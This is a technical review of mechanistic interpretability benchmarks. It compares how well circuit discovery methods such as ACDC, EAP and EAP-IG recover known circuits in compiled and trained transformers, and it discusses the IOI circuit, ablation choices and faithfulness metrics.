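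Tan and colleagues also tried to add 30 more programs from TracrBench. One did not compile within the time limit. They trained a network for each of the other 29 with strict IIT, then reloaded it and checked whether it reproduced its program's outputs on new inputs. Twenty-one networks failed, which left only 8 usable.

The check kept faulty models out of the benchmark, but the failure rate shows that strict IIT can't yet turn every program into a test case. More tuning might fix some of the failures, since Gupta and colleagues found that results on some tasks varied considerably with the random seed and the weight of the strictness loss. For now, the benchmark will over-represent programs that are easy to train this way, and a method's score on those may not hold for harder ones.

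### Building the same circuit in another architecture

Neither loss involves attention heads. IIT needs only a network with parts whose activations researchers can swap between runs, and Geiger and colleagues used it on three quite different architectures.

The first was ResNet18, a convolutional network. It received a grid of four handwritten digits and was trained to classify the one that the top-left digit pointed to. Geiger and colleagues aligned each digit with a quadrant of an early layer. On test data with combinations absent from the training data, interchange intervention accuracy was 95% with IIT and 21% with ordinary training.

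They also trained a network that combines convolutional layers with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to follow commands in a grid world. They aligned slices of the recurrent state with variables such as the target's colour and its distance. IIT raised the interchange intervention score from 44% to 71% on new colour combinations, but only from 0.3% to 5% on commands that needed longer action sequences. The third network, a transformer called BERT, labelled the relation between two sentences. It reached nearly 100% when the aligned vector was in layer 6 or later, and did worse when the vector was in an earlier layer.

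IIT can be applied outside transformers, but these results do not show that it produces equally reliable ground truth in every architecture. The recurrent model fell far short of the 100% that InterpBench requires, and Geiger and colleagues did not penalise components outside the circuit. IIT's success also depends on the choice of alignment. In ResNet18, it worked only when each quadrant lay directly above its digit, and it was ineffective near the output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) likewise notes that different mappings can give different results.

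RASP programs raise a further problem, because a select-aggregate operation corresponds naturally to an attention head. Mamba has no attention heads, so the builder would have to choose which part of the state holds the average that frac_prevs needs. A transformer and a Mamba model built from this program could share the same variables and order of steps, but not the same components or edges. A fair comparison would have to score methods on the variables the two networks share.

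Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, did something similar within the transformer family. They wrote six RASP programs that all decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers, and two detect duplicates by counting. For each program, they used the technique of Gupta and colleagues to generate 100 networks with different architectures and weights, all with an accuracy of at least 96%. Researchers can therefore vary the program without changing the task, and vary the architecture without changing the program. Sun and Toneva's own measure of whether two networks work the same way averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

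### Turning a trained network back into a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, translating a small, conventionally trained GPT-2-style transformer into a program in the paper's own dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each normalisation layer without changing the model's behaviour. The program has a variable for every path through the network, so its length grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model gave 56 lines and a four-layer model gave about 16 million.

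Huang and colleagues then prune the program by removing parts that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replacing learned operations with simple ones from a library. Pruning reduced both models trained to find the most frequent character to equivalent three-line programs, which use each character's frequency as its output score. They count a result as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs, at every position that counted in training.

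The method succeeded only on models that also worked on inputs longer than those seen in training. For algorithmic tasks, 8 of 11 models did, and the method produced programs for all 8 but for none of the other 3. For formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules, such as balanced brackets), 14 of 17 models handled longer inputs. The method succeeded on 9 of those 14 and on none of the 3 that couldn't handle longer inputs.

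As an answer key, the resulting program is only partly independent of circuit discovery methods. The translation comes from the weights and doesn't use patching, so at that stage it shares no assumptions with those methods. But the full translation is usually too long to serve as a key, so the method prunes it with an existing circuit discovery technique that ablates edges, and the program can miss what that technique misses. The 90% threshold also allows the program's output to differ from the model's on up to one input in ten. Different pruning penalties can produce different programs, although Huang and colleagues report that these are often similar. Running the method on semi-synthetic models would show how often it recovers the right program, because researchers already have the program that each network was trained to follow.

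## How well do discovery methods recover known circuits?

On small transformers with known circuits, the best discovery methods rank nearly all true edges above nearly all false ones. But when limited to as many edges as the true circuit has, they typically miss about four in ten of the true edges. Which edges they miss depends partly on how they measure an edge's importance.

### How the methods work

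Most methods start with pairs of prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. They also need a metric, L, that measures how well the model does the task.

Exact edge patching tests one edge at a time. A transformer adds its components' outputs together, so researchers can change what component v receives from component u without changing what u sends elsewhere:

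effect(u → v) = | L(clean run with this edge corrupted) − L(clean run) |

This is a case of path patching, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as intervening on one path while leaving the rest of the network untouched. Every edge needs its own run of the model, and GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

The methods differ on a toy network with redundant inputs, whose output is min(A + B, 1). A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true circuit contains the edges from A and B to the output, but corrupting either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so exact patching scores each edge 0 and misses both.

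ACDC also corrupts one edge at a time, but it leaves unimportant edges corrupted while it tests the rest. It works backwards from the output and removes an edge if doing so increases the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the remaining circuit by less than a threshold τ. In the toy network, if ACDC tests A's edge first, it removes that edge because the output stays at 1. Removing B's edge would then change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. ACDC therefore finds only the edge it tests second.

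*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports one real case in which the order affected the results. The results also depend on the replacement values. On two compiled models, ACDC did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced it as a linear approximation to exact patching:

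score(u → v) = (u_corrupted − u_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂(input to v)

Running the model once on each prompt gives the output of every component u. One backward pass from the clean run gives the gradient at every component v, and a multiplication gives the score for each edge. Researchers average each edge's scores over many prompt pairs and rank the edges by absolute value.

The approximation fails when the gradient on the clean prompt poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. In the toy network, A + B is 2 on the clean prompt, so a small change in A leaves the output at 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and EAP misses both edges. KL divergence from the original model can't serve as the metric, because it is at its minimum when nothing has been changed, so every gradient is zero.

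On a small transformer that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores correlated only weakly with those from exact patching (R² = 0.27) and overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. This alone doesn't show that EAP is worse at finding circuits, since exact patching also makes mistakes. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

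EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Unboxing the Black Box* credits to Hanna and colleagues, replaces the single gradient with an average over K points between the clean and corrupted states:

score(u → v) = (u_corrupted − u_clean)ᵀ · (1/K) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input to v) at point k

EAP-IG moves the input embeddings, the activations or the edges themselves from one state to the other, depending on the version. Suppose A and B shrink together from 1 to 0. The gradient is 0 until their sum falls to 1, then 1 for the rest of the way, so it averages 0.5. Each edge scores (0 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.5, and EAP-IG finds both. But two inputs that each independently added 0.5 to the output would get the same scores, so you can't tell from the scores that either input alone is enough. EAP-IG can also go wrong if it uses too few points to catch a sharp change, or if the points in between produce activations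 that never occur on real inputs.

Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep. It gives each component a mask value m between 0 and 1 and replaces the component's output with m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the original model's, with a penalty for keeping more components. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. An edge version learns one mask per edge. Because the aim is a small circuit with the right outputs, the penalty favours keeping only one of A and B. The optimisation can also settle on a solution that isn't the best.

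| Method | Edges found in the toy network | Cost for one model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Neither | One forward pass per edge, which can run in parallel |
| ACDC | One | Up to one forward pass per edge, in sequence, for each threshold |
| EAP | Neither | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG | Both | Forward and backward passes at each of K points |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | Usually one | A full training run for each penalty setting |

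### The 2024 InterpBench comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main InterpBench models and compared the edge AUROC. ACDC did best overall:

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

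Gupta and colleagues label their test as Mann–Whitney, but their published values fit a paired test. A paired test compares two methods model by model, so it can detect a small lead if it is consistent. This could explain why edge-based subnetwork probing has a lower p-value than EAP-IG despite a smaller effect size. Mann–Whitney ignores which model each score came from. With 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.742 would give a p-value of about 0.02 in that test, rather than the published 0.0004.

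A comparison of EAP-IG and ACDC on 16 models found no significant difference (p = 0.099), but this doesn't establish that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, as Gupta and colleagues conclude. ACDC's lead over edge-based subnetwork probing is also uncertain. Five methods make ten pairs, so a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005. ACDC's leads over EAP and component-based subnetwork probing easily meet that threshold.

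Part of the low score for component-based subnetwork probing may come from converting components to edges, which can add false edges. The edge version uses the same learning technique and scored much closer to ACDC. Every method except plain EAP beat ACDC on a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even.

### Why small gradients can hurt EAP

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients in their models may explain why plain EAP did badly. For classification tasks, they ran EAP with cross-entropy loss, which is close to its minimum when a model is confidently right. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct answer's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, so at p = 0.9999 it is only −0.0001.

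Small gradients can lower AUROC only if they shrink unevenly, because AUROC depends only on the order of the edges and dividing every score by 1,000 would not change it. A prompt with p = 0.99 has a gradient 100 times larger than one with p = 0.9999, so a few less certain prompts can dominate an average over prompts. Gradients may also vanish on some true edges, as in the toy network, while staying above zero on edges that matter less. EAP-IG computes most of its gradients at points away from the clean prompt, where the model is less certain, which would explain why it did much better.

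### How many true edges do the methods find?

Yin and colleagues counted the errors of EAP, EAP-IG and their own method, CircuitLasso, on the same 16 models. CircuitLasso doesn't intervene on the network. It records activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and then uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components:

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

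X holds the activations, and A holds the coefficients, which may only run from earlier components to later ones. The penalty λ‖A‖₁ sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the rest mark the edges. CircuitLasso took about 16 seconds per model, against 34 for EAP and 49 for EAP-IG. Its weakness is that two components can be correlated without one affecting the other. When Yin and colleagues applied it to concepts inside GPT-2 Small, it linked words ending in "-self" to hunger and thirst. They call this a spurious correlation, probably from words that often appear together.

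The error counts below are averages per model, for circuits that average 3.3 edges:

| Method | False edges | Missed edges | Misses as share of errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 72% | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 75% | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 81% | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The edges EAP-IG identifies are usually correct, but it finds only about half of the circuit. CircuitLasso returns slightly fewer false edges but misses slightly more true ones.

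Nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges. In each, EAP-IG found one edge and reported no false ones. These circuits presumably consist of one component, with an edge from the input and an edge to the output. Reporting only one of the two edges leaves a circuit that can't carry information from input to output. Requiring the reported edges to form a complete path might recover many of the missing edges with little downside.

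The methods also fail on the same models. On one that decides whether a sequence of numbers is rising, falling or constant, all three methods missed all three true edges and reported two false ones. Errors in the ground-truth circuit could cause this, but the model kept 96% of its accuracy when Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside that circuit with average activations. The ground-truth circuit therefore seems to have the right components, although this check does not test individual edges.

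The error counts depend on where each method cuts off its list. Tan and colleagues reran the older methods on 16 models, 15 from InterpBench and one that they had trained themselves. In one test, they allowed each method to report at most as many edges as the true circuit has. The table shows medians:

| Method | AUROC over all thresholds | Precision at true size | Recall at true size |
|---|---|---|---|
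| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Plain EAP comes close to EAP-IG here, with about twice the recall that Yin and colleagues measured. The two studies used different sets of models and different averages, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, EAP's poor result in 2024 was probably due partly to how Gupta and colleagues ran it.

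The top three methods have an AUROC of at least 0.96 but a recall below 0.6, which is possible because the median true circuit has only 5.7% of the edges. This test is still easier than finding a circuit in an ordinary network, where nobody knows the true circuit's size.

### Learning to predict circuits

The methods described so far start from scratch on every model. Tan and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network on models with known circuits and used it to predict the circuits of new models. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, describes each edge by its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts and by its gradients. The network passes information between related edges before scoring each one.

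The exchange matters because the effect of corrupting one edge can depend on whether another is corrupted. Tan and colleagues define the interaction of two edges as the effect of corrupting both minus the sum of their separate effects. In the toy network, corrupting either edge alone has no effect and corrupting both has an effect of −1, so the interaction accounts for the whole effect (−1 − (0 + 0) = −1).

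A fair test needs models that differ from the training examples, and many InterpBench models share a circuit. Tan and colleagues treated two models as related if they matched in any of five ways:

- the same program apart from names and constants
- the same program structure
- provably identical behaviour
- the same circuit
- circuits with the same shape and the same types of component

Each group of related models went entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. The training set had 25 models in 7 groups, and the test set had 16 models, each in its own group.

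On the test models, Graph Circuit Learning had a median AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version without the exchange between edges. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC. These scores use ten fixed circuit sizes, as in the MIB benchmark. When each method could report at most as many edges as the true circuit has, Graph Circuit Learning had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.46, both lower than those of ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. Without the exchange, precision fell to 0.38 and recall to 0.30, much larger drops than in AUROC.

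The method generalises to new circuits, including in larger networks. The largest test model had 1,520 candidate edges, compared with 262 in the largest training model. But all the models are small transformers from the same family, and seven groups provide little variety. One of the 46 versions that Tan and colleagues tried scored 0.931 in cross-validation on the training models but had a median of 0.816 on the test models. They did not select that version, but the drop in its score shows how unreliable validation on so few groups can be.

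Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks. It trains a small network to choose which edges to keep so that the model's output stays the same, and it does not need known circuits. Its median AUROC was 0.950 with the ten fixed sizes but 0.887 over all thresholds. PGExplainer was just ahead of Graph Circuit Learning on the first measure and well behind on the second, so small differences in AUROC should not be used to decide which method is better.

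### Naming what each component does

After finding a component, researchers still need to explain what it does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can do this, using AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 labelled components. The agent receives a circuit and example inputs and outputs. It must describe each component, assign it one of five roles (indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner) and work out the overall task. In the frac_prevs model, for example, the MLP that detects x is an indicator, and the attention head that averages the MLP's results is an aggregator.

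The agent already has the right components, so its score doesn't measure whether it could have found them. The score is the share of correct labels, not precision and recall over edges. An agent might also convincingly describe a component that a discovery method had included by mistake, and this benchmark would not reveal the error.

Khan and colleagues built an agent that inspects a component's activations, proposes a role and then writes code to test the idea by intervening on the component. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times in total. They ran it with four language models:

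| Language model | Correct roles | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so current agents would probably do better.

The role scores are inflated because 72 of the 163 components are mappers, so an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The benchmark also inherits InterpBench's many duplicate circuits.

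Identifying the task is weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit, because the agent may be able to infer the task from the examples alone. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same language model as their own agent but no fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as their agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four.

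Results on these small models did not carry over well to a larger one. Khan and colleagues tested three of the agents on ten components of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. Its descriptions often presented activity that correlated with the answer as a cause of the answer.

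### Limits of the benchmarks

True edges are probably far more common in the tiny InterpBench models than in a language model. A circuit of 66 edges, the largest in Tan and colleagues' test set, would make up only 0.2% of the edges in GPT-2 Small. A method that finds 80% of true edges and wrongly reports 2% of the others would have a precision below 0.1 on a circuit of that size in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.71 on the median circuit above.

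Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, so the components outside its circuit do little. In a language model, components outside a given circuit serve other tasks, and some will respond to accidental differences between the clean and corrupted prompts. Methods may therefore report many more false edges on language models than on InterpBench, where most errors are missed edges.

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that any method that fails on it will also fail on leading language models. This inference is reasonable for failures that come from a method's logic, such as missing an edge because another one can replace it. It is less convincing for plain EAP, because the small gradients that seem to have hurt it may result from how Gupta and colleagues trained the models.

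Every network in these comparisons is a transformer. ACDC and EAP need only a network whose edges researchers can replace, so they could in principle run on a state-space model such as Mamba. But the scores above don't show how many true edges they would find in such a model.

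## Can published circuits in trained models stand in for ground truth?

Researchers often score automated methods against a reference circuit, usually the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. In a 2026 test, two of the standard methods recovered only 60% of the attention heads on a list taken from that circuit. We can't tell from the score alone whether the methods or the list was wrong.

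### How the IOI circuit became an answer key

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
- Previous token heads and induction heads, two classes that work together, detect the same repetition by another route.
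- S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from "John", the subject of the sentence.
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.
- Negative name mover heads partly counteract the name movers.
- Backup name mover heads take over some of the copying if researchers ablate the name movers.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour, whether it leaves out anything important and whether it contains anything unnecessary. The results supported their account but pointed to remaining gaps. GPT-2 Small itself gets only about 80% of the prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

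Few other behaviours had been worked out head by head, so developers of automated methods began to test whether their tools could find the same heads. Some papers now call this ground-truth recovery, including *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), which trains an agent to prune GPT-2 Small's edges. The agent's circuits contained all 7 known components for gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement, two other behaviours with published circuits.

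These scores measure recall but not precision, and the circuits have 628 and 480 edges. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges between 158 components, so each component is an endpoint of about 400 edges on average. A random set of 628 edges would include about eight from a typical component, and would miss that component only about once in 3,000 draws. If a component counts as found whenever the circuit includes at least one of its edges, random circuits would have equally high recall. Khadka showed that random circuits of the same size fail to reproduce the behaviour, which is much better evidence for the agent's circuits than their recall.

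The circuit's fame also creates a problem for evaluating tools built on language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit from memory, including the layer and index of individual heads. An agent with that knowledge could reproduce the published circuit without analysing GPT-2 Small.

### The CircuitKIT test

CircuitKIT, a software library released in 2026, puts many discovery methods behind one interface. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six of its methods on the IOI task and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit.

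| Method | Patching score | Zero-ablation score | Published heads found | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adaptively chooses the points between the clean and corrupted states. IBCircuit learns which components to keep, and CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the network. The first two scores measure how much of the behaviour remains, with 1 meaning full recovery, when everything outside the circuit takes its value from a corrupted prompt (patching) or is set to zero.

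The Jaccard index is the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either. EAP's list and the key each have 15 entries and share 9 heads, so EAP's index is 9/(15 + 15 − 9) = 0.43. Precision equals recall because the lists are the same length. Fifteen components drawn at random from the model's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers would include 1.4 of the key's heads on average, for a recall of 0.10, so ACDC's recall of 0.13 is close to chance. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low score to the test, which converts the varying number of edges ACDC returns into a fixed number of components.

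The perfect patching scores are weaker evidence than they seem because they probably come from circuits much larger than the 15 components used for recall. In another of the paper's tests, the same sparsity setting kept 70% of a model's components, which would be about 109 of GPT-2 Small's 156. A circuit that large can preserve the behaviour even if its components are poorly ranked. EAP-IG's circuit did only 2.1 times as well as random circuits of the same size.

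### Is the method wrong, or the key?

EAP missed six of the listed heads and reported six other components instead. These may be mistakes, but some of the listed heads are backup name movers. A method that measures effects in the intact model should rank those heads low, which reduces its recall against the list.

The six extra components are just as ambiguous. The key lists only 15 of the 26 published heads, so a method that reports one of the other 11 loses precision even if Wang and colleagues were right about all 26. The key also has no MLP layers. Each of the three EAP methods included the first MLP layer among its 15 components, and this had to count as an error. CD-T's 15 components included 12 MLP layers, so it could have found at most three of the listed heads.

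EAP's true recall is 0.60 if the published circuit is exactly right, but 1 if the heads EAP missed do nothing on these prompts and the extra components it found matter. The published score is 0.60 in both cases because it is calculated from the published circuit. To tell which is true, researchers have to test the disputed components directly or put the published circuit through the same tests as the new circuits.

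### The choice of ablation changes the answer

Wang and colleagues reported that the published circuit preserves 87% of the model's preference for the correct name when the heads outside it are replaced with their average activations over prompts with random names. But the circuit also specifies which heads feed which others, and this test left intact many connections that are not part of it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) ablated those connections too. The figure rose to almost 150%, so the isolated circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Results also varied greatly between prompts, and few were close to 100%.

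Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine a correct circuit, because the ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation and mean ablation define different tasks, so they can yield different circuits that are both correct. Setting the components outside the circuit to zero removes everything they contribute, including any signal that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must contain the mechanism that makes the model output a name. Replacing their outputs with averages over IOI prompts preserves that signal, since it is the same in every prompt, and the circuit only has to determine which name is correct.

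They illustrate this with the two compiled models on which ACDC had done poorly with activations from corrupted prompts. The answer key contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but ACDC used values from other inputs, so it dropped the edges that carry the same information in every input. Miller and colleagues rebuilt the key using corrupted inputs and changed two competing algorithms to ablate edges instead of whole components. All three algorithms then recovered the key perfectly. ACDC's earlier poor results came from a mismatch between the key and the method, even though the programs were fully known.

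The CircuitKIT test has a similar mismatch. The published heads come from an analysis that used averages, the EAP methods rank components using corrupted prompts, and the last faithfulness score uses zeros. These differences alone could explain some of the disagreement in the table.

### Fixing the intervention

Researchers can accept this argument and still have a ground truth if they make the intervention part of the question. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's causal effect is identifiable for a fixed input and a fixed corruption. Running the network with and without the change gives the exact effect. For example, the question "What happens to this prompt's output if this edge takes its value from that prompt?" has one correct answer, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the circuit.

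This reply is correct, and those effects are sound ground truth for methods such as EAP that estimate them. But a circuit is a single set of components meant to cover many prompts. To get from effects to a circuit, researchers must also choose how to average over prompts, where to set the cut-off and how to handle redundancy.

Averaging edge effects across prompts hides a lot of variation. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on IOI prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates of these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

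Redundancy can leave several correct circuits even when everything else is fixed. In the earlier toy network with redundant inputs, keeping only A's edge works as well as keeping only B's, so choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two options.

Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a tiny exclusive-or network and found 85 perfect circuits, which shows how common such ties can be. They also found that one circuit can have several valid interpretations, so choosing a circuit would not settle what it computes. Several algorithms could match a network's behaviour under interventions, and a single algorithm could match different parts of its activation space.

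*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends the argument to language models. It calls a circuit ε-faithful if the circuit's performance on a task is within a tolerance ε of the full model's. A model has "strong" non-uniqueness if two ε-faithful circuits share few edges. The paper searches for such pairs by penalising overlap, so it can show that very different circuits exist, but not how often an ordinary method would return one instead of another.

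### Unstable methods and multiple answers

Discovered circuits also change when researchers rerun the same method on slightly different data. Méloux and colleagues (2026) resampled each task's dataset 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each resample. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 72% of their edges.

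Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the IOI task in a one-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama model, one group of settings returned nine edges and another returned six, and the two results shared one edge.

These results are good evidence against trusting a single run, but much weaker evidence that the model has many valid IOI circuits. The two circuits each disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, and the resampled circuits disagreed with it on 44% on average. Circuits that fail to reproduce the model's behaviour can differ because the method is unreliable, even if only one correct circuit exists. Showing that several circuits are valid would require finding different circuits that each reproduce the behaviour.

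### Different edges, same mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides such circuits. The task is to continue a repeated sequence of words. After A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should predict D. The study divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. It ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

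In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, which made the circuits look specialised. To test whether this reflected different mechanisms, the study took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that ACDC had found in only one. In Pythia-410m, these extra edges helped almost equally across conditions, raising accuracy by 45 percentage points on their own condition and by 43 points on the others. The same number of random edges added only 2 points.

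Two further results support the same conclusion. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. In the same models, copying internal activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another switched the output to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

To check whether the tests could detect different mechanisms, the study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six of these models, direct ablations first confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The tests then showed that the circuits for the two rules differed in both their edges and what they could do. The study did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside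 components, so differences on that scale remain possible.

Circuits with different edges therefore don't necessarily use different mechanisms. To claim that they do, researchers need to show that the circuits fail on each other's inputs, or that interventions on them have different effects. Some IOI circuits may use different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which different sentence templates produced systematically different IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small.

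Interchangeable edges also make a single circuit a poor answer key. In Pythia-1.4b, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, even though both circuits came from the same method, model and task and worked about equally well. If one served as the key, another of equal size would have a precision and recall of about 0.56. Keeping only the edges that recur in most conditions gives a more stable key. Sets of these edges had an average index of 0.656 in the same model.

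### Agreement can also mislead

A high overlap between circuits can be as hard to interpret as a low one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero. The two models' sets of top ten attention heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.67, which suggests that the models share much of their circuit.

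But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same low-numbered heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores had not changed. Ties might also explain why ACDC's top 15 in the CircuitKIT test included a whole row of heads from layer 10.

Overlap between repeated extractions also needs a random baseline before it can indicate that a circuit is stable. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. Random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 for the model with 75% of its weights at zero.

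Circuits can also agree because some components matter for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, EAP-IG's component-level circuits for any two tasks had a Jaccard index of at least 0.62, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. A method could therefore score well against a published IOI circuit by finding generally important components. Circuits made of individual neurons overlapped by at most 0.19, except for two closely related question-answering tasks. Scoring another task's circuit against the published IOI circuit would show how much of a method's recall is specific to IOI.

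### What a published circuit can support

A published circuit works well as a consistency check. If a new method finds the same heads using different evidence, such as the weights, the agreement supports both results. Agreement is weaker evidence if the new method also relies on patching. If the results disagree, researchers can test the components that differ. For example, they could test whether the heads that EAP missed are backups by ablating them together with the name movers.

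A published circuit can also give a lower bound on agreement. Suppose V is the set of all circuits that are valid for a given task, intervention and tolerance. If the published circuit K belongs to V, then for any reported circuit R:

best recall of R against any circuit in V ≥ recall of R against K

The inequality holds because K is one of the circuits in V, so the best match can't be worse than the match with K. A recall of 0.60 then means the method found at least 60% of some valid circuit, and possibly all of another. The bound depends on K being valid under the intervention used to test the method. A list of 15 heads from a 26-head circuit may not be valid, since it could leave out heads the task needs.

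A paper that uses a published circuit as ground truth should report that circuit's score under the same intervention, along with the prompts and the rule for ties. It should also rerun the method on resampled prompts. If the method's circuits share only 60% of their components from one run to the next, a recall of 0.60 against the published circuit is not evidence that the method failed.

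## Do faithfulness scores identify the right circuit?

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Low faithfulness is a good reason to reject a circuit, but high faithfulness is much weaker evidence that the circuit has the right edges. A less accurate circuit sometimes scores higher than a more accurate one.

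### How faithfulness is calculated

For their benchmark, MIB, Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for a counterfactual prompt. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated.

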